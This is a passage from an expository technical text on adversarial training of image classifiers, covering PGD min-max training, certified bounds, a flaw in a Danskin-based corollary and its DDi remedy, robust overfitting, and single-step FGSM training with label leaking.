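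The ℓ∞ projection treats each pixel separately. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) analyses a continuous version of PGD in which a pixel that reaches its limit stops moving while the others continue. Seven steps of 2 can move a pixel 14 levels, which is enough to reach either limit from the original value but not to cross the full range of 16.

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, so training with k steps takes k + 1 times as long as ordinary training. That is eight times as long for the 7 steps used on CIFAR-10 and 41 times as long for the 40 steps used on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running the attack from several starting points within a batch, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

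### The loss surface around an image

PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum. The loss is an irregular function of hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and a method that only increases it step by step can stop at a local maximum below the highest one. To find out how much this matters, Madry and colleagues ran PGD from many random points in the balls around MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. For some images they used 100,000 starting points and continued each run until the loss levelled off.

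The loss rose quickly and then flattened out. For any one image, the final values clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the adversarially trained ones had much lower values. The runs did not all reach the same peak. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped but stayed considerably higher than at a random point.

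Some of the adversarial perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image. Under a linear approximation, these would lower the loss, so FGSM could not have found them.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find significantly better maxima than PGD. A network that resists PGD should then resist all such "first-order" attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which aims to protect only against attackers with limited computing time. Nearly all large-scale machine learning relies on first-order methods, so in their view this limit excludes few practical attacks.

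Madry and his colleagues acknowledged that isolated points of higher loss might exist. Runs of PGD that end at similar losses can also differ in whether the network classifies the example correctly. A run that ends at a loss of 0.6 leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.55, so the network is still right, while one that ends at 0.8 leaves it with 0.45, and the network may be wrong. Such differences matter in their own MNIST tests, where accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 91.8% with one starting point and 89.3% with 20.

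Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain how a single run of an attack can miss a mistake. Their example is a linear classifier with one input and three classes, where class 0 is correct. Moving the input left eventually makes the classifier predict class 2, while moving it right raises the score of class 1 but never enough to change the prediction. An attack that raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class moves left from half of the starting points and right from the other half. With two random starts, it finds the mistake 75% of the time. An attack that targets each wrong class in turn always finds it.

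They repeated this with a million random three-class linear models. PGD with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attacker could change to a wrong class, but on only 92.39% of those with just one wrong class within reach. Good classifiers tend to leave fewer wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD may overestimate the robustness of good classifiers more than that of weak ones.

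Gowal and colleagues' attack, MultiTargeted, gives each wrong class its own runs. They proved that it always finds a worst-case perturbation if the network is linear inside the ball and each wrong class gets at least one run. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were nearly linear near the data, and MultiTargeted beat ordinary PGD on all four that they tested. For the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which is far from linear, adding random starts helped more than changing the loss. Both attacks use only gradients, so these results don't contradict the conjecture about first-order attacks, but they show that a few runs of PGD on cross-entropy are a poor substitute for the full range of first-order attacks.

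### Network size

Robustness requires a more complicated decision boundary. A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the squares drawn around those points, in which case the boundary has to bend to avoid the squares. Mądry and colleagues expected such boundaries to require larger networks, and tested this on both datasets.

On MNIST, Madry et al. started with a small convolutional network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in its fully connected layer. They repeatedly doubled all of these, up to 16 times the original size. When they trained the smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same class, even though they could learn to classify clean digits accurately with ordinary training.

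The min-max cost can favour a collapsed network that ignores its input. Such a network has the same loss everywhere in the ball, so no attack can raise it. With ten equally common classes, assigning each a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.3, ignoring the image minimises the cost, even if the network could have classified clean digits well. Goodfellow's mixed cost gives half its weight to the clean loss, which works against this collapse.

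Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with a version ten times wider on CIFAR-10. They reported the final training loss on whichever images the network trained on.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
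| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Extra width alone made ordinary networks slightly more resistant to FGSM, but they still failed almost completely under PGD. With PGD training, the wide network's training loss was about a fiftieth of the standard network's. Its clean accuracy was 7.9 points higher, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 2.1 points higher.

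The wide network classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under the PGD attack, which Mądry and colleagues took as evidence that the optimisation problem is tractable. Its robustness carried over to fewer than half of the test images, with 45.8% classified correctly under attack, and a failure to fit the training data cannot explain this.

### Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For the main MNIST experiment, Mądry and colleagues used the largest network in the series, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 fully connected units. With ordinary training, it reached 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3. They then trained it on adversarial examples made with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. The table gives the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks on both datasets, with the number of attack steps in brackets.

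| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40) | 50.0% (7) |
| PGD with more steps | 91.8% (100) | 45.8% (20) |
| PGD with more steps and 20 random starts | 89.3% (100) | – |
| PGD on a margin loss | 94.0% (40) | 46.8% (30) |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% (100, with 20 starts) | 64.2% (7) |

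Both networks pass basic checks for gradient masking, since multi-step attacks fool them more often than single-step attacks, and white-box attacks more often than transferred ones. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points on MNIST and by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack fell by more than four points when the attacker took 20 steps instead of the seven used in training, so the seven-step attack had often stopped short of the worst point.

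The strength of a transferred attack depends heavily on the network it was made for. PGD images made for an ordinarily trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network left the robust network with 86.0% accuracy, almost as high as on clean images. Images made for another PGD-trained copy cut it to 64.2%. A defender who tests only with attacks transferred from ordinary networks would therefore overestimate robustness.

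Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". Later CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard RobustBench keep about 65% accuracy under stronger attacks. These models use larger networks and, in some cases, a million synthetic training images.

The networks also resisted perturbations smaller than those used in training, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once ε exceeded 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports retraining the network at every ε from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, with 40 PGD steps each time, but training failed at every value above 0.3. No method could succeed at 0.5 or above, since the attacker can make every image a uniform grey. That argument doesn't apply at 0.4, though the distortion is already easy to see.

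### Thresholds in the MNIST network

The MNIST network is small enough to inspect, and Mądry and colleagues found that it had learned a simple trick. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each had a single non-zero weight. A filter normally combines a pixel with its neighbours, but these only rescaled one pixel, subtracted a constant and set negative results to zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$$

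In this formula α is the filter's weight, not the step size of the attack. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a black background pixel has a value of 0 and gives an output of 0. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.3, the output is still 0, so the change doesn't reach the second layer. A white ink pixel has a value of 1 and gives an output of 0.5. Lowering it to 0.7 reduces the output to 0.2, which still distinguishes it from the background.

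The first layer therefore outputs three copies of the image, each with a different threshold. Training also made the output layer favour some digits over others, and a second network trained from different random weights had nearly the same bias. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to attack and that the networks learned to predict them less readily.

They then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled the resulting models on every test image. The thresholds may contribute to robustness but are not enough to produce it.

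Thresholding works on MNIST because nearly all pixels are close to black or white. The pixels of a photograph take values across the whole range, so a threshold would discard much of the picture. This is one reason the 89.3% on MNIST may not show what min-max training can achieve elsewhere.

### What a solution would guarantee

Solving the min-max problem would protect against attacks that nobody has invented yet, because no allowed change can cause a mistake on an image whose worst loss is below 0.69. The average worst loss, ρ(θ), also limits the robust error. Each image that an attacker can get misclassified adds at least 0.69 to the sum of the worst losses, so the robust error is at most ρ(θ)/0.69 and reaches zero if ρ(θ) does.

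The wide CIFAR-10 network shows how far practice is from this guarantee. If PGD had found the true maximum loss for each training image, the network's training loss of 0.0218 would limit its robust error on those images to about 3.1%. But PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum, so the true worst-case loss could be higher. Ruling this out requires methods that bound the loss from above. A low loss on the training images also doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones. Under PGD-20, the same network misclassified 54.2% of the test images.

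Mądry and colleagues nevertheless wrote of a path towards "guaranteed" robustness. They combined the min-max cost with the conjecture that PGD comes close to the best that any first-order attack can do. If so, a network that resists PGD resists all first-order attacks. This argument rests on experiments, and other researchers could test it by attacking the networks.

### The public challenge

In the summer of 2017 Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their networks. They released the training code and the architecture of one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network but kept the weights secret. They also published a fingerprint of each weights file so that anyone could later check that they had not swapped the network. According to *mnist challenge* (2017), MNIST entrants had to submit altered versions of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3.

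The best black-box attack on MNIST used a neural network to generate the perturbations and left the secret network with 92.76% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, nobody beat the organisers' own transfer attack, which left 63.39% (*cifar10 challenge*, 2017). The organisers released the weights in October and December 2017 and opened new leaderboards for white-box attacks.

| White-box attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
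|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one start | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD, several starts | 89.62% (50 starts) | 45.21% (10 starts) |
| MultiTargeted with added margin-loss runs, by Gowal and colleagues | 88.36% | 44.03% |

*Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) later lowered these figures to 88.13% and 44.00% by choosing starting points at which the network's outputs differ more than they do at random points. The best attack on the MNIST leaderboard, from August 2021, lowered accuracy to 88.00%, and the organisers stopped accepting submissions in May 2022. Almost four years of attacks had lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 1.62 points below its level under the organisers' strongest initial attack. This is an unusually good record for a defence from that period, given how quickly Athalye and colleagues broke most of the others they examined.

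The results broadly support the conjecture about first-order attacks, provided that PGD has enough computation. Gowal and colleagues lowered the MNIST accuracy to 88.21% with carefully tuned but otherwise ordinary PGD. This took 1,000 steps from each of 1,800 starting points, or 1.8 million gradient computations per image, compared with 40 in training. On CIFAR-10, the attack with better starting points cut accuracy to 44.45% with 400 steps per image, slightly below the 44.51% that tuned PGD reached with 180,000.

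One MNIST entry fits the conjecture less well. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to 88.25%, further than PGD did with 50 random starts, which suggests some gradient masking. The learned thresholds may be responsible, because a pixel below the threshold does not affect the output and so gives PGD no gradient to follow. The effect is small, since tuned PGD reduced accuracy slightly further than Square Attack did, but even this network looked somewhat more robust under standard PGD than it was.

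## Where min-max training falls short of its theory

In theory, a network whose min-max loss is zero resists every allowed perturbation. In practice, PGD may miss the worst perturbation, a training step that lowers the loss on one perturbation may raise it on another, and a network that resists attacks on its training images may not resist attacks on new images.

The failure on new images has the largest measured effect. On CIFAR-10 it can lower robust accuracy by eight percentage points, though researchers can recover most of that by stopping training earlier. Missed perturbations matter most to people who need a guarantee. The problem with the training step comes from a mathematical error in the 2017 preprint by Mądry and colleagues, but the error seems to have done little harm to the networks people usually train.

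### Bounding the worst loss from above

For any image, the true worst loss lies between the loss that PGD finds and any proven upper bound:

$$\text{loss at PGD's point}\;\le\;\text{true worst loss}\;\le\;\text{a proven upper bound}$$

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points an attack finds, which is only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. This bound can fall because the network has become more robust or because its worst points have become harder to find, and the training loss looks the same in both cases. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, instead minimised an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so if the bound is low, the true worst-case loss must be low too.

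Wong and Kolter start from the set of all logits that the network can produce as the input varies within the perturbation ball. This set is non-convex, and exact methods for searching it are too slow even for medium-sized networks. They therefore enclose it in a larger convex set that is easy to search. If no point in the larger set changes the prediction, no allowed perturbation can change it either.

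The extra room comes from the ReLU units, which turn an input $\hat z$ into the output $z=\max(0,\hat z)$. Suppose that $\hat z$ must lie between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u. Wong and Kolter replace the exact rule with three inequalities:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le\frac{u(\hat z-\ell)}{u-\ell}$$

On a graph, these inequalities allow every point in the triangle above the ReLU's bent line. If ℓ = −1 and u = 1, a unit with an input of 0 outputs 0, but the inequalities allow any output from 0 to 0.5. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no relaxation.

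The relaxation can make a safe classifier look unsafe. Take a single input x between −1 and 1, and suppose that a wrong class leads the correct one by

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)-0.6$$

This lead is largest at x = 0.5, where it is −0.1, so the classifier is always right. But at x = 0.5 the relaxed version lets the first unit output 0.75 instead of 0.5. This raises the lead to 0.15, so the method cannot certify the classifier.

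Finding the worst point in the enlarged set is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Solving one for every image and every wrong class would take too long. However, every linear program has a "dual" problem, and any valid solution to the dual gives a guaranteed bound on the original. Wong and Kolter showed that this dual has nearly the same structure as backpropagation. Once the limits ℓ and u are known, a single backward pass gives a number $J_j$ for each wrong class j, and the correct class's lead over class j can never fall below $J_j$. Putting these guaranteed leads into the cross-entropy gives the training cost:

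$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-J_j}\Big)$$

For example, with two wrong classes and guaranteed leads of 2 and 3, the worst loss is at most 0.17. An image has a certificate if every $J_j$ is positive. The share of test images without a certificate is an upper bound on the robust error under any attack within the ball.

Wong and Kolter trained small networks this way on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in the same format), a human activity recognition dataset, and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The last two columns of the table give the range in which the true robust error must lie.

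| Dataset | ε | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, certified training | Error under PGD, certified training | Guaranteed maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The bounds are useful only because the networks were trained on them. For the ordinarily trained MNIST network, PGD caused an error rate of 81.68%, but the guaranteed maximum was 100%, so the bound gave no information. Training on the bound also moved the decision boundary farther from the images. For a correctly classified digit, the smallest per-pixel change that might alter the prediction rose from about 0.007 with ordinary training to about 0.1 with certified training.

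The certificates also work on new inputs whose correct label is unknown, because the same calculation shows whether any allowed perturbation could change the network's prediction. If none could, the input cannot be an adversarial version of an image that the network would otherwise classify correctly. Flagging every input without this guarantee will catch all adversarial examples within the ball, but it will also raise some false alarms.

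These guarantees reduce accuracy and require much more computation. On Fashion-MNIST, the clean error more than doubled. The perturbations were also small: ε on MNIST was a third of the limit that Mądry and colleagues used, and ε on SVHN was about two and a half brightness levels, compared with the usual eight on CIFAR-10. Training the MNIST network took five hours on one graphics card, which was between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training and longer than PGD training with 40 steps. To find ℓ and u, the method must pass a separate vector through the network for every input pixel, and more for every unit whose input might change sign. Wong and Kolter considered this completely infeasible for ImageNet.

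Later work narrowed the gap between proven robustness and robustness measured under attack on MNIST to less than one percentage point for the most robust model that Croce and Hein tested. The loss of accuracy has been harder to remove. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) argues, from experiments on synthetic data and images, that training on such bounds reduces robust accuracy as well. A certified network may therefore be less robust to real attacks than a PGD-trained network without a certificate.

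The public challenge suggests that PGD missed few mistakes on the two networks that Mądry and colleagues released. But this evidence is not a proof, and it does not apply to defences that make gradients less informative.

### A training step that can raise the worst loss

Even if PGD finds the worst perturbation, a weight update that lowers the loss at that perturbation may not lower the worst-case loss, because the attacker can switch to a different perturbation after the update.

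Mądry and colleagues relied on a theorem from the 1960s by Danskin. For a single image, let $\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ be the worst loss, and let $\Delta^*$ be the set of all perturbations that reach it. The theorem requires a closed and bounded set of perturbations and a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights is continuous. It gives the rate at which the worst loss changes as the weights start to move in a direction h:

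$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*}\;h^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

If only one perturbation maximizes the loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the model's weights equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. Training can then hold the perturbation fixed while computing the gradient, and a small enough step against the gradient will lower the worst-case loss.

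The 2017 preprint adds a corollary that covers ties. It states that if $\bar\delta$ is any one of the worst perturbations and the gradient $g=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\bar\delta,y)$ is not zero, then moving the weights in the direction −g lowers the worst loss. The proof puts h = g into the theorem:

$$\varphi'(\theta;g)\;\ge\;g^\top g\;>\;0$$

This shows that a step along +g raises the worst loss, while the corollary requires that a step along −g lowers it. For a smooth function, the second claim follows from the first because reversing the direction reverses the sign of the slope. But when several perturbations tie for the maximum, the worst loss can have a kink and rise in both directions.

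The university lecture *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023) illustrates the error with a model that has a single weight w. The attacker picks δ between −1 and 1 to maximise wδ, so the worst loss is |w|. At w = 0, every δ gives the same loss. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and by the corollary, lowering w should reduce the worst loss. But |w| rises whichever way w moves from 0.

In that example no step could have helped, since w = 0 is already the best weight. The corollary can also fail when some step would help. Suppose a network has two weights, and two attacks on it are equally bad. The loss has gradient (2, 1) under attack A and (−1, 1) under attack B. The table shows how fast each loss changes in three possible directions.

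| Direction of the weight update | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1), against A's gradient | −5 | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1), against B's gradient | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A step against either attack alone, however small, raises the worst loss. The direction (0, −1) lowers both losses, but training on a single adversarial example per image would not find it.

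Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, published the counterexample and proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). DDi collects several attacks on each image, for instance by running PGD from different starting points, and computes a weight gradient $g_m$ for each attack. It then looks for the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length:

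$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\lVert\sum_m\alpha_m g_m\Big\rVert_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad\alpha_m\ge0,\;\;\sum_m\alpha_m=1$$

DDi then moves the weights a fixed distance in the opposite direction. In the example, multiplying A's gradient by α and B's by 1 − α and adding the results gives (3α − 1, 1). This vector is shortest when α is one third, where it equals (0, 1), so DDi moves the weights in the direction (0, −1). DDi requires more computation, since running PGD from ten starting points takes about ten times as long as running it from one.

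In a CIFAR-10 experiment, DDi training was more stable than PGD training and made networks robust faster in the early stages. But Latorre and colleagues used smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using the average and spread of the current batch. Most image classifiers use ReLU units and batch normalisation. On those networks ordinary PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. In the lecture, Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, concedes that the lack of a descent direction "does not seem to matter" in practice.

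The two-attack example suggests one possible reason. Suppose both losses start at 1 and change in proportion to the step, with a step size of 0.1. A step against A takes the loss under A to 0.5 and the loss under B to 1.1. B is now the worst attack, so the next two steps go against B and bring the losses to 0.6 and 0.9, then to 0.7 and 0.7. Three steps in the direction (0, −1) would also have ended at 0.7 and 0.7, so the later steps made up for the initial rise in the worst loss.

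Optimisers for convex functions with kinks often zigzag, but they provably approach the minimum if their steps shrink at a suitable rate. This guarantee does not apply to deep networks, because their worst-case loss is not convex in the weights. Training may still zigzag, since it takes many thousands of steps and attacks each image repeatedly.

Exact ties are probably rare in real training, but near-ties are common and have a similar effect. If the losses in the example had started at 1 and 0.99, Danskin's theorem would have guaranteed that a tiny step against A lowers the worst loss, yet a step of 0.1 would still have raised it to 1.09. The closely clustered PGD losses that encouraged Mądry and colleagues also mean that an attacker usually has other perturbations to turn to.

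In their preprint, Mądry and colleagues acknowledge two other mismatches with the theorem. ReLU and max-pooling units make the gradient jump at some weights, though training is very unlikely to land exactly on one of those points. PGD also stops at local maxima, so they apply the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum is the highest point. Training then makes progress against that part of the ball, but the argument does not guarantee progress against a worse perturbation elsewhere. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, and that training seems to work anyway.

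DDi has its own problem in text classifiers. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) used DDi to train the language model DeBERTa to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then attacked the model with TextFooler, which replaces words in the review.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96% | 17.82% |
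| PGD training | 88.24% | 19.92% |
| DDi | 87.90% | 56.54% |
| Ordinary training with every update rescaled to the same length | 88.56% | 47.22% |
| Ordinary training with logits scaled up afterwards | 88.96% | 54.35% |

The last two models were not adversarially trained, yet they appear almost as robust as the DDi model. All three models at the bottom of the table are extremely overconfident. The DDi model gave its predicted class an average probability of 99.97%, so changing a word hardly affected the output, and the attack had little information for choosing which words to change. Raina and colleagues traced this overconfidence to the step in DDi that gives every update the same length. When they replaced that step with gradient clipping, which shortens only unusually long updates, the average confidence fell to 97.16%. Most of the overconfident models' apparent robustness disappeared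 once the attacker rescaled the logits to more normal values. These experiments cover only text, so they do not show that DDi's gains on CIFAR-10 are illusory, but the same rescaling would be an easy way to check.

### Robust overfitting

The min-max objective averages the worst-case loss over the whole distribution of images, but training uses only a finite sample. Mądry and colleagues saw the worst-case loss on the training images fall steadily and took this as a sign that the network was becoming more robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and measured the error under attack on test images throughout training. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end, even though the training loss was still falling.

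Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. It is a different problem from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that can occur in single-step training. They found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | ε | Lowest test error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
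| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train robust models that other researchers had released. Limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead gave the same pattern. The increase was smaller on CIFAR-10, from 28.4% to 31.1%, and even larger on ImageNet, from 63.0% to 94.8%.

Ordinary training rarely behaves like this. Deep networks can usually fit their training data perfectly and keep improving on test data, so researchers normally train for as long as they can. When Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate more gradually instead of cutting it abruptly, the error still rose, though more smoothly, and its lowest point was higher. Wider networks reached lower errors but also got worse with further training. Mądry and colleagues were therefore right that size helps, but it does not prevent robust overfitting.

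The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that was most robust during training. Choosing that version by its score on the test images would overstate its robustness, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used the error on those to decide when to stop. For a smaller network, the version chosen this way had a test error of 46.9% under attack, almost the same as the 46.7% of the best version at any point in training.

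They also tried, on the same small network, other standard remedies for overfitting. Weight penalties discourage large weights, cutout hides a patch of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. Finally, they added 500,000 previously unlabelled images that an ordinary classifier had labelled.

| Remedy | Lowest test error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
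| L1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

None of these networks, when trained to the end, beat the 46.9% from early stopping. Of the remedies, only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping when combined with it. Even then, the error varied a great deal from one pass through the data to the next, so it still mattered which version the researchers kept. The improvement from extra images fits the view that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification.

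Early stopping also changed how researchers should compare loss functions. TRADES, a 2019 loss that separates accuracy from stability, had seemed a large improvement over PGD training because of its reported error of 43.4% under a 20-step attack on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%, so the reported figure depended on stopping early. With the same architecture and attack, early-stopped PGD training reached 42.3%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of almost every newer algorithm then available. A new loss that beats PGD training only at the end of a long run may only delay overfitting.

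Instead of stopping early, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, changed the cost. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds a second maximisation, this time over small changes v to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

Each image gets its own perturbation $\delta_i$, but all images in a batch share the same weight perturbation $v$. The set $\mathcal V$ limits the change in each layer to a small fraction of the norm of that layer's weights. At each training step, the algorithm first attacks the images as usual. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights.

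AWP trains networks to keep their loss low when the weights change a little. Suppose two networks both have a worst-case training loss of 0.02, but a small change to the weights raises it to 0.50 in one and 0.05 in the other. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues has the same value for both, while AWP's objective is much lower for the second. The hope is that a network that depends less on its exact weights also depends less on the particular training images. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for ordinary training, perturbs the weights in a similar way but leaves the images unchanged.

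*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found in CIFAR-10 experiments that small weight perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, but most of AWP's gain came from suppressing robust overfitting. Larger perturbations lowered the best robust accuracy considerably. The paper attributes this drop to the network using capacity to withstand changes to its weights, which leaves less for withstanding changes to the images. AWP therefore needs careful tuning, and early stopping provides part of its benefit without perturbing the weights.

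Other researchers have tried to reduce robust overfitting without adding terms to the loss function. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* changes the optimiser to regulate how much each image contributes to the weight update, and reports less robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Robey and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss function itself, and report that it disappears when the attacker maximises a different loss from the one the defender minimises.

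## Single-step training and its sudden collapse

Replacing the seven PGD steps used on CIFAR-10 with a single FGSM step cuts training time from about eight times that of ordinary training to about twice. This saving can make adversarial training practical on large datasets. But a network trained this way can lose all its resistance to PGD in fewer than a hundred batches, while its accuracy on clean images and against FGSM rises.

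### Mixed batches on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the single-step cost from small datasets to ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes of photographs. They attacked k of the m images in each batch and gave the attacked ones a weight λ:

$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{clean}}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\in\text{attacked}}L(\theta,x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)\Big)$$

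With m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, the attacked images receive 23% of the total weight, compared with half in Goodfellow's cost. Clean and attacked images had to share a batch for batch normalisation to work well. The attack took one step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε of up to 16 brightness levels for every image, because networks trained at one fixed ε resisted only attacks of that size.

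The table gives the accuracy of an Inception v3 network at ε = 16 levels.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps that raise the loss | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Single-step training protected networks almost completely against single-step attacks but gave no useful protection against multi-step ones. Kurakin and colleagues still expected a network trained this way to be fairly safe from attackers who could not see its weights, because multi-step attacks transfer poorly between networks. Of the FGSM images that fooled one Inception v3 network, 56% also fooled a second copy trained from different random weights, compared with 13% of those from the multi-step attack towards the least likely class.

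### Label leaking

When the same researchers both trained and tested with FGSM, the network was more accurate on images attacked at ε = 8 (88.7%) than on clean images (76.6%). They called this label leaking. FGSM computes its step from the correct label, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels carries information about that label, and a network can learn to recognise the pattern. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label but wrongly when it did not.

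The effect disappeared when the attack took many steps or did not use the true label. With steps towards the least likely class, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% at ε = 8. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the true label with the network's own prediction. Using that prediction in training gave only 40.9% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 37.9% for a network with no adversarial training, and for training they recommended a random class or the least likely one. They also went back to Goodfellow's MNIST network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 digits, too few for anyone to have noticed.

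Their explanation may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to true labels, and attributes it to the gradients. For small ε, a correlation between gradients turned slightly negative, so a step along the clean image's gradient lowered the loss. On this account, label leaking occurs because the loss surface has changed so that FGSM moves in the wrong direction, not because the network has decoded the label.

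Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 using only FGSM images, and its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. They attributed this to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. They added that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train on.

### Two ways to make the cost small

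The single-step cost is the average loss at the point FGSM finds:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\,y)\big]$$

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a flexible network can make the loss on FGSM examples small either by having a low loss everywhere in the perturbation ball or by having a loss surface on which FGSM fails to find the high points.

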